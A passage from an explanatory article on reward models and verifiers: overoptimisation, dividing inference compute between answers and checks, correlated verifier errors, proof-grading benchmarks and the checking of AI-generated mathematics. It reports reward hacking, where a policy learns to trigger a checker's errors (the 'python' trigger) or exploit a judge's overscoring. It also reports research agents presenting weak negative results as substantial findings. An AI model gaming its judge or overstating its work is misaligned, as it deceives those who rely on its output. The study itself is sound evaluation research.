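A simple remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels, by giving more weight to existing examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. Periodic retraining improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the original data, and those may be the ones the reward model scores too highly.

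Fresh labels avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, four rounds over the same total distance would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.36 to 3.24. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because short rounds depend heavily on the start of the fitted curve, where it rises infinitely steeply, which Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also assumed that α and β stay the same as the policy improves, which would not hold if its later errors were harder to judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* addressed that problem by improving the verifier along with the generator.

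### Why a more accurate judge can be less useful

On a fixed test set, each of a reward model's mistakes counts in proportion to how often it occurs, but training gives some mistakes far more weight. With a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the reward-model error that matters for training as an exponentially weighted average. An undeserved high score can do enormous damage, but an undeserved low score may hardly matter if there are many other good responses.

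Suppose 1% of a policy's stories end with a twist that makes them no better. The judge scores these stories 5 and all others 0. With λ at 1, the optimal policy uses the twist in 60% of its stories. A new judge might be much more accurate on ordinary stories but score those with the twist 6. It would be more accurate on a test set with few twist stories, but the optimal policy would use the twist in 80% of its stories.

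Mistakes that the policy can't predict do less harm. Gupta and Joshi explain that if errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, they scale the training signal by TPR − *F*, which mostly slows learning. The survey describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues compared such errors with mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger. When the checker rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A different trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the policy did not learn to use it.

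The usable gap is how much the judge can still improve the current policy. Early in training, the judge can correct many ordinary mistakes. As the policy stops making them, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the judge accepts or even rewards, much like the subtler errors of strong generators. The original test set doesn't show this change because its errors are fixed. To find out whether the judge can still catch the policy's mistakes, developers have to test it on new answers from the current policy, with reference labels from a source that wasn't used to train the judge.

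## Dividing inference compute between answers and checks

A developer with a fixed inference budget can divide it between generating answers and checking them. Suppose a generator writes *S* answers, a verifier checks each one *V* times, and one check costs λ times as much as one answer. Measured in answers, the total cost is

*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*).

With λ = 1, a budget of 64 is enough for 64 unchecked answers or for 8 answers with 7 checks each, since 8 × (1 + 7) = 64. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no checks. Best-of-N selection uses the checks to pick the answer with the best average verdict.

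The table applies this budget to a made-up question that the generator gets right 10% of the time. Each check has a TPR of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.3, and errors are independent across checks.

| Answers | Checks per answer | Chance that at least one answer is correct | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | >99% | depends on the vote |
| 32 | 1 | 97% | 25% |
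| 16 | 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 8 | 7 | 57% | 56% |
| 4 | 15 | 34% | 34% |

With 32 answers and one check each, about three correct answers and nine wrong ones pass, and the verdicts give no way to choose among them. With 4 answers, the verdicts are almost always right, but usually none of the answers is correct. A vote among 64 answers usually succeeds if the wrong answers are all different, but almost always fails if the generator gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. If the budget rises to 256, both the number of answers and the number of checks per answer have to grow. The best of these power-of-two splits is then 32 answers with 7 checks each, which succeeds 95% of the time.

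### Small models with trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, showed early on how much checking can improve accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a separate verifier to predict which ones reached the right answer. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and they used the top one as the answer. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

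Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain from adding a verifier to the gain from making the model 30 times larger, but the two systems used different amounts of inference compute. If scoring a solution takes about as much compute as writing it, the small generator and verifier together used about seven times as much compute per question as the large model.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, although the two pairings should take about the same compute to run. They suspected that their verifiers relied on fairly coarse signs of error. Song and colleagues' Qwen-2 grid shows the same pattern, but there the largest generator did better with no verifier than with the smallest one. A large generator with a small verifier can therefore outperform the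 reverse pairing even if the small verifier makes its results worse.

The 6-billion-parameter verifier selected correct solutions more often as the number generated per problem rose to about 400. Beyond that, accuracy fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated too highly. Voting among the top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. It worked best with the top 3 to 5 solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

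### Voting and checking at equal cost

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal et al., 2025) compared majority voting with checking at equal compute. Llama-3.1-8B answered 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's written verifications checked each answer up to 32 times. The verifier reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the checking method selected the answer with the highest average score.

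Checking looked very efficient when only answers were counted, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. But a check could be twice as long as an answer (λ = 2), so an answer with 32 checks took 65 times the compute of an answer alone. Even with a quarter as many answers, checking would then take about 16 times the compute of voting. Across all the splits tested, checking needed 8 times the compute to match voting's best result. Voting levelled off at around 128 answers, which would put the crossover at a budget equivalent to about 1,000 answers, far above a budget of 64.

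The table gives their results for other models and benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model. Compute is shown relative to the amount at which voting reached its best result.

| Model | Verifier | Questions | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting, and compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
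| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost doubled at 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | GPQA-Diamond | not given | 2.5% at 256× |
| QwQ-32B | prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Voting was the better use of a small budget in every case. Checking became worthwhile at a smaller budget for the 70-billion-parameter model and the reasoning model than for the small ones, but the benchmarks and types of verifier also differed. The tests were small, and a gain of 2.5% is less than two questions on the 64-question GPQA sample and less than one on the 30-problem AIME 2025.

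Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest MATH level. Verifier quality also mattered. With Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that the prompted one needed to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues expect checking to become more compute-efficient as models get better at it.

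They then estimated how the best *S* and *V* grow with the budget by fitting power laws on MATH.

| Model | Exponent for answers | Exponent for checks per answer | Growth in answers and checks when the budget grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× and 2.5× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× and 2.1× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× and 2.7× |

The number of answers should therefore grow faster than the number of checks per answer, *V*. Checking should still take a larger share of a larger budget, because that share is λ*V* ÷ (1 + λ*V*), which rises with *V*. With λ at 2, 8 checks per answer take up 94% of the compute, and 20 checks take up 98%.

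These exponents can't show how the best split changes with model size. When checks use nearly all the compute, *C* is approximately λ*SV*, so the two exponents should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. The errors in the fits are therefore probably larger than the 0.04 difference between the two Llama models' exponents for checks. The Llama models also used different kinds of verifier.

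### When a larger pool makes checking easier

Cobbe and colleagues found that more answers give a verifier more chances to make a mistake. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found that a larger pool of answers can also make the verifier's task easier. In its experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors.

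To isolate the verifier's contribution, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions that had at least one correct answer in the pool and that voting got wrong. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though the number of checks per answer stayed the same. They call this "implicit scaling".

Their explanation is that correct answers vary in quality. Some reach the right result with gaps or small mistakes, and a verifier may reject them. Best-of-N selection needs only one correct answer that is also rigorous. If 5% of answers are correct and a fifth of those are rigorous, a pool of 20 has an 18% chance of containing one, while a pool of 200 has an 87% chance. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that looks rigorous, so accuracy could fall again if the pool grows further or the verifier is weaker.

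When the best-scoring answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times, and the answer that won the most comparisons was selected. Models often miss an error in a single answer but can recognise it once they know where to look, and they can find that place by seeing where two answers diverge. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
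|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checks, no comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On MATH, checks alone did slightly worse than voting, but checks combined with comparisons did better. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 answers was correct and 124 gave the same wrong result, so voting would have failed even with more samples. The correct answer got a verification score of 98%, while none of those 124 scored above 36%. However, each score in the table comes from a single run, and the AIME set has only 15 questions.

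Without shortcuts, generating 200 answers and checking each one 50 times would take about 130 million tokens per AIME question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak answers after 10 checks reduced this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduced it to $12. Flash's verdicts still raised Pro's AIME score to 7, but on MATH they produced a score of 456, below the 460 from voting.

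The results also depended on careful instructions. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult answers left over from their experiments and asked other models to judge them, giving those models only a description of the task.

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answer picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% |
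| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have balanced accuracies of only about 54% and 56%, compared with 84% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These rates don't describe verification in general, because all five models are now old and the test was deliberately hard. The effect of repeated judging may be a more lasting result. When each model judged the pairs five times and took a vote, its existing tendency became stronger, so GPT-4o's score fell from 43.2% to 35.4% while o1-preview's rose from 84.5% to 92%.

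### Learning from rewards or from worked examples

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, asked when verification becomes more valuable as the budget grows. The budget, *H*, is the number of tokens a model may write for one question. Their term "verifier-based" includes both reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and search with a verifier at test time. The alternative is fine-tuning a model to imitate correct worked solutions, with no information about which ones are better.

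In their theory, a model earns nothing until it reaches the right answer and then one point for every remaining token in the budget, so faster solutions earn more. Verifier-based methods pull ahead under two conditions:

- Heterogeneity: the base model's solutions to the same problem earn widely varying rewards, for instance because some reach the answer much sooner than others.
- Anti-concentration: the base model has a reasonable chance of producing a solution that earns more than its own average.

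A model that imitates varied solutions also learns to copy the slow ones. Rewards let it favour the fast ones, if it sometimes produces them. With *n* training examples and an inference budget of *H*, the shortfall from imitation can be at least of order *H*/√*n*, while a simple verifier-based method has a shortfall of at most order *H*/*n*. If *n* grows in proportion to *H*, the shortfall from imitation grows as √*H* and the verifier-based one stays roughly constant, so the advantage of verification doubles each time the budget quadruples.

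This advantage is measured in tokens, and the maximum reward is *H*, so an advantage of √*H* shrinks as a share of the budget as *H* grows. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the difference in accuracy keeps growing.

In experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse when the base model's solutions were more varied, and verifier-based methods improved more than imitation as test-time compute increased. At 32 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues found that best-of-N search beat s1, a model trained by imitation, across a range of compute budgets. These results support using some form of verification at all three sizes, but they don't show how much inference compute should go to separate checks, since a model trained with rewards may need none.

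### Why repeated checks stop helping

If checks made independent errors, a few would be enough to make almost any answer reliable. Suppose each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent checks would both accept only 9% of wrong answers, and ten would all accept almost none.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and the system returns an answer only if it passes all *k* checks. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct before checking, the share of returned answers that are correct is

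*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)·*m*ₖ],

where *m*ₖ is the average of α*ᵏ* over all wrong answers. The first check removes mostly the obvious errors, so the second faces a more convincing set, and so on. Each further check therefore adds less evidence than the one before.

The table compares three cases in which a single check has a false-accept rate of 30%. In Han's correlated example, the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column shows a simpler, made-up case in which the verifier always accepts a fifth of wrong answers and accepts the others 12.5% of the time.

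| Checks | Independent errors | Han's correlated example | Fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 83.3% |

A single check can't show whether a verifier's errors are independent, but by the tenth check, the true failure rate in Han's example is about 3,000 times what independence would predict. If the verifier has a fixed blind spot, checks after the second add almost nothing. Averaging the verdicts, as Singhi and Zhao did, has the same weakness. Fifty checks give a precise estimate of how often the verifier accepts an answer, but the verifier can accept a wrong answer every time.

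Extra checks can do harm if the verifier rejects some correct answers. Han gives an example in which an average correct answer is 2.2 times as likely to pass a check as an average wrong one. The first few checks help, but with enough checks, so few correct answers pass them all that almost all the remaining answers are wrong.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and the correlation between checks' errors could be higher or lower in real systems. Developers can estimate it by checking each wrong answer twice. If a single check accepts 30% of wrong answers, two checks with independent errors would both accept 9%, compared with 15% in Han's example. The wrong answers must come from the generator in use, since its errors may be ones the verifier tends to miss. Song and colleagues' larger models gave almost the same verdict every time over 64 repeats, which suggests that repeating checks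 may help less with stronger models.

### Combining different verifiers

Different verifiers may catch different errors. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* tests this with Weaver, a method that combines up to 33 open reward models and prompted judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
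|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

A plain average of ten verifiers did worse than the top-ranked verifier alone. Weaver instead discards the least reliable verifiers, turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes, and gives more weight to votes from more accurate verifiers. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data, because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

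Accurate verifiers agree more often than chance, so how often they agree is evidence of their accuracy. Suppose half of the answers are correct and two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, or 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated to the truth and to each other, both would accept an answer 36% of the time, but here they both accept 45%. With enough pairs of verifiers, Weaver can estimate each verifier's accuracy from these rates.

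This calculation assumes that verifiers make independent errors on any given kind of answer. Two verifiers with the same blind spot also agree more often than chance, so Weaver could give both too much weight. In the experiments, combining up to 15 verifiers raised accuracy by as much as 8.5% over the best single one, but each added verifier helped less than the last. The researchers attribute this to shared biases on hard questions. Han cites a more pessimistic finding, that nine frontier judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

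Running all the verifiers took 35.35 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each) per question. The researchers therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores, which reduced the compute to 1.01 exaFLOPs and kept 98.2% of the accuracy. They report a 99.97% reduction, which makes sense if both totals include about 1 exaFLOP for generating the answers and the percentage covers only verification. In the budget formula, λ*V would then fall from about 34 to 0.006, and checking would fall from 97% of the compute to less than 1%.

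A trained verifier that uses little compute could therefore change the best split far more than any adjustment to *S* and *V*. But the researchers trained the small model on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20% of the same benchmark. The model may do worse on unfamiliar tasks, or on subtler errors from a better generator.

### Does the best share for checking change with model strength?

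None of these studies measured the best split of compute between answers and checks across a series of models from weak to strong, so no general trend has been established. A stronger model changes both answering and checking, and the effects of these changes on the best split can cancel out.

In the worked example, the best way to divide a budget of 64 was 16 answers with 3 checks each. If generator accuracy rises from 10% to 30% while the verifier stays the same, the best split becomes 8 answers with 7 checks each, which succeeds 93% of the time. Fewer answers are needed to include a correct one, so more of the budget can go to checking. If the verifier also improves, to a TPR of 0.95 and a false-accept rate of 0.10, the best split returns to 16 answers with 3 checks each and succeeds 99% of the time. If errors became subtler, the best split would shift back towards more checking, unless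 the verifier couldn't detect them at all.

Weaver improved on voting by 16.0 points with Llama 3.3 70B and by 12.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B. But the 70B generator also had larger verifiers, and the comparison did not hold compute fixed.

More recent work shows that reasoning models can still benefit from separate checks, even though they already check their work as they solve a problem. *V₁* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, write 16 solutions to each programming problem and compare them in pairs. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 40.2% for a single solution to 63.9%. Lu and colleagues found only tiny self-verification gains in reasoning models, which may be because their verifiers judged one answer at a time. *V₁* also found single-answer checks less useful than comparisons on AIME 2025, so the method of checking may matter as much as the number of checks.

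Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies whether to accept a finished answer or take another step to work on it, and identifies a longer initial reasoning budget as the most important baseline in its experiments. The formula *S*(1 + λ*V*) omits this option because it treats answer length as fixed. Comparing only voting and checking therefore can't show that either is the best use of compute for a reasoning model.

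Several 2026 methods decide where to check during inference instead of fixing the split in advance. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) concentrates checks on the intermediate steps where uncertainty is highest. On MATH, it was more accurate than best-of-N or majority voting and used 44% fewer verifier calls.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks steps during generation, but it accepts or rejects each step with a probability based on its score instead of always keeping the best. This limits the damage from a verifier's mistakes. For example, if a wrong step scores 0.95 and a right one scores 0.90, weighting steps by their scores makes the wrong one only 6% more likely, but raising the scores to the 20th power makes it almost three times as likely. The method had higher average accuracy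 than the alternatives and generated fewer tokens, but the token count excludes the verifiers' compute. Each verifier had about 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the main generator.

*CoBa* (2026) weights each token by the model's parameter count to account for model size. After each step, it chooses whether to generate another answer, check an existing one or stop. Across three generators and five reasoning benchmarks, it matched sampling and self-evaluation methods that used much more compute. When it fails despite having a correct answer in the pool, the verifier needs to improve, but when the pool has no correct answer, the next unit of compute should go to generating another one.

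## Work that only experts or proof checkers can judge

Most of the studies so far used questions with short reference answers that a program can compare with a model's output. Proofs, research papers and software have no answer key of this kind, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Expert review avoids the answer-key errors that distort some benchmarks, but it takes so much time that the datasets are small.

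### Olympiad proofs marked step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a proof of every problem, divided into steps, without using tools. Discarding unsuitable responses left 200 proofs with 1,860 steps in total.

Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked the proofs step by step and could consult the official solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, made an unjustified leap or relied on an earlier wrong step. Marking a proof took 90 minutes on average and reviewing the marks took another 63, for a total of more than 500 hours.

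The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct, but the paper's figures imply that only 42 of the 200 proofs were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but completed only 4 correct proofs out of 72.

Twenty-nine verifiers then judged every step without seeing the official solutions. The table shows ten of them. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, counts a proof as accepted if the verifier accepted all its steps. Without any verifier, the value in that column would be 21%.

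| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Accepted proofs that were fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 54% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 25% |
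| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 24% |

The weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and a 36-billion-parameter verifier from ByteDance accepted the step. The rejection rates are less precise than they would be if the 780 wrong steps were independent. Each flawed proof had about five wrong steps on average, many of them wrong only because they relied on an earlier wrong step, so a verifier that misses the first error may be counted wrong several times for one mistake.

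All the verifiers judged the same steps, so the differences between their results can't come from the generators. Among the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token, size made little difference. Those with 8 to 32 billion parameters rejected between 36% and 38% of wrong steps. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, rejected 46%. Qwen3-8B rejected 38% of wrong steps, compared with 13% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, and also accepted more of the correct ones. At 14 billion parameters, the improvement between generations was smaller, from 33% to 37%. The Qwen3 models reasoned at length before judging, which may account for much of their advantage.

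Longer reasoning also helped within a single model. Raising gpt-oss-20B from its low to its high reasoning setting increased the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates from 60% to 71%. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made no meaningful difference, as one would expect if the judgements shared the same errors.

All three generators, when acting as verifiers, caught Claude's errors most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's proofs, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate generator, with more fully correct proofs than Gemini.

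### What the two percentages can show

Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each problem, the percentage of a model's own steps that were correct with the percentage of those steps that the model judged accurately. The percentage judged accurately was higher for all three models on all but a few problems. They concluded that verifying a proof tends to be easier than writing it, and that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the generators they check.

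If *s* is the share of correct steps, the difference between the two percentages is

*s*·TPR + (1 − *s*)·TNR − *s* = (1 − *s*)·TNR − *s*(1 − TPR).

A verifier that accepts every step scores zero. The difference is positive only when the verifier rejects more wrong steps than correct ones, so the result shows that the models did not simply approve all their own work. But the size of the difference depends heavily on *s*. The table uses a TPR of 0.975 and a TNR of 0.44, close to Claude's overall rates.

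| Share of correct steps | Verification accuracy | Difference | Difference for a coin toss | Accuracy of the best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.35 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | +0.21 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | +0.07 | −0.30 | 0.80 |

When most steps are wrong, this verifier does only slightly better than a coin toss and much worse than rejecting every step. When most are right, it appears to have only a small advantage. As in the earlier examples with a fixed verifier, the difference narrows as the generator improves.

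The two tasks are also unequal because one early mistake can make a model's later steps wrong, while a verifier can still judge those steps correctly. The share of accepted proofs that are fully correct better indicates a verifier's usefulness, but the figures above pool proofs from three generators. A verifier could therefore raise that share considerably just by rejecting proofs that resembled Claude's, since nearly all of Claude's were flawed.

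### Provers and graders across generations

To tell whether the difference has narrowed, researchers would need to have several generations of models both write and grade proofs, and have experts mark the results. Pandit and colleagues tested verifiers from more than one generation, but their three generators were all top models from the same period.

Other proof-grading benchmarks don't settle the question either, partly because their graders receive help. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its developers found it a reasonable proxy for human graders, but still relied on experts for their main results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a marking scheme written for the specific problem, a strong underlying model and combining several judgements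 were all important for good grading. Using the resulting grader to choose the best of several proofs worked almost as well as choosing with perfect knowledge. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also includes a reference solution and a marking scheme.

A grader given a known solution can compare a proof with it, which is easier than checking the proof of a new theorem. Comparing this grader's accuracy with that of a prover working without the solution would make the generator–verifier gap look too large.

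The choice of reference judge matters too. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, tested possible graders on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems. It also tested them on 60 problems from its training data, treating Gemini 3 Pro's grades as correct. The graders differed very little on this second set, but that test measures agreement with Gemini, including any mistakes it makes.

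Their score also doesn't penalize a grader for being consistently too strict or too lenient by the same amount. That is reasonable for GRPO, which compares each proof with others in its group. But a grader that gave every proof two points too many could still get a perfect score, even though its grades would be a poor guide to whether to trust any single proof.

Newer models have become better at checking a fixed set of proofs, at least in the families that Pandit and colleagues tested. It is still unknown whether this improvement has kept up with the increasingly subtle errors in newer models' proofs.

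### Research questions without a reference solution

In research, even experts may have no finished solution to compare with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked around this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and having the papers' authors grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to GPUs.

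The agents reviewed the literature, fixed software faults and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.

Each agent could also ask a separate copy of the model to review its paper. Over repeated rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But it listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

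Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this points to a generator–verifier gap in research, but acknowledge that they can't establish the reviewer's accuracy. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The true negative rate looks high, but the true positive rate is unknown because the sample contained no good papers. One could measure it by adding the original authors' own papers and other strong submissions to the sample and seeing which the AI reviewer accepts.

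The sample is tiny, and the human graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so they are probably not specific to one model.

Experts can also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A model reviewer could therefore disagree with one committee fairly often without being worse than the other committee.

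### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can avoid some of this inconsistency by writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the checker works properly, it rejects every invalid proof of the formal statement, however subtle the mistake, so its true negative rate (TNR) doesn't fall as generators improve.

Proofs are harder to write in a form that a proof checker can verify. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), models had up to 40 turns to prove each of 200 graduate-level statements in Lean, and could search and run code. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of them.

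A formal check is also no evidence that a written proof is correct unless the written proof matches the formal one. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the two versions differ. In one part of the argument, the Lean proof splits an integral differently and does not use a published result that the written proof cites.

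Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician who led a study of the mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code could prove the theorem while the written argument remained unchecked. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and that the explanation they are reading is the one the computer checked.

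### Checking ability and checking capacity

Checking ability is how well a person or model judges the work it examines, measured by true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), while checking capacity is how much work it can examine in a given time. When more output goes unchecked, the generator–verifier gap can seem to grow even if each check is as good as before.

Suppose reviewers examine a share *c* of outputs, chosen at random, and the rest go through unchecked. The share of wrong outputs that get through is then 1 − *c*·TNR. If reviewers examine 90% of outputs and catch 70% of the wrong ones they examine, 37% of wrong outputs get through. If they later improve to catching 90% but examine only 60% of outputs, the share that gets through rises to 46%.

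If people hold back work until it has been checked, a lack of checking capacity creates a backlog. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists was keeping the 1,147-page proof private until convinced it was correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

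People cannot read at that rate. At the olympiad annotators' pace, one person would need about 1,840 hours, roughly a working year, to mark and review 722 proofs. Research papers usually take much longer to check than competition solutions.

Lean can add checking capacity, but it has covered only part of the release. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten earlier results, with proofs that the company helped to formalise. Computing time may not be the main obstacle, since OpenAI said the Navier–Stokes work took about 88 hours to solve and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

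Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint reported that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many manuscripts experts had read carefully by then. If they had read 100, the rate among those would be 17%. Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without those problems and a record of how OpenAI decided what to release,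 outsiders can't calculate how accurate the model was before checking or how much the checking improved its accuracy.

Experts can check even fewer proofs when the writing is poor, because each one takes longer. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### Code review at twice the output

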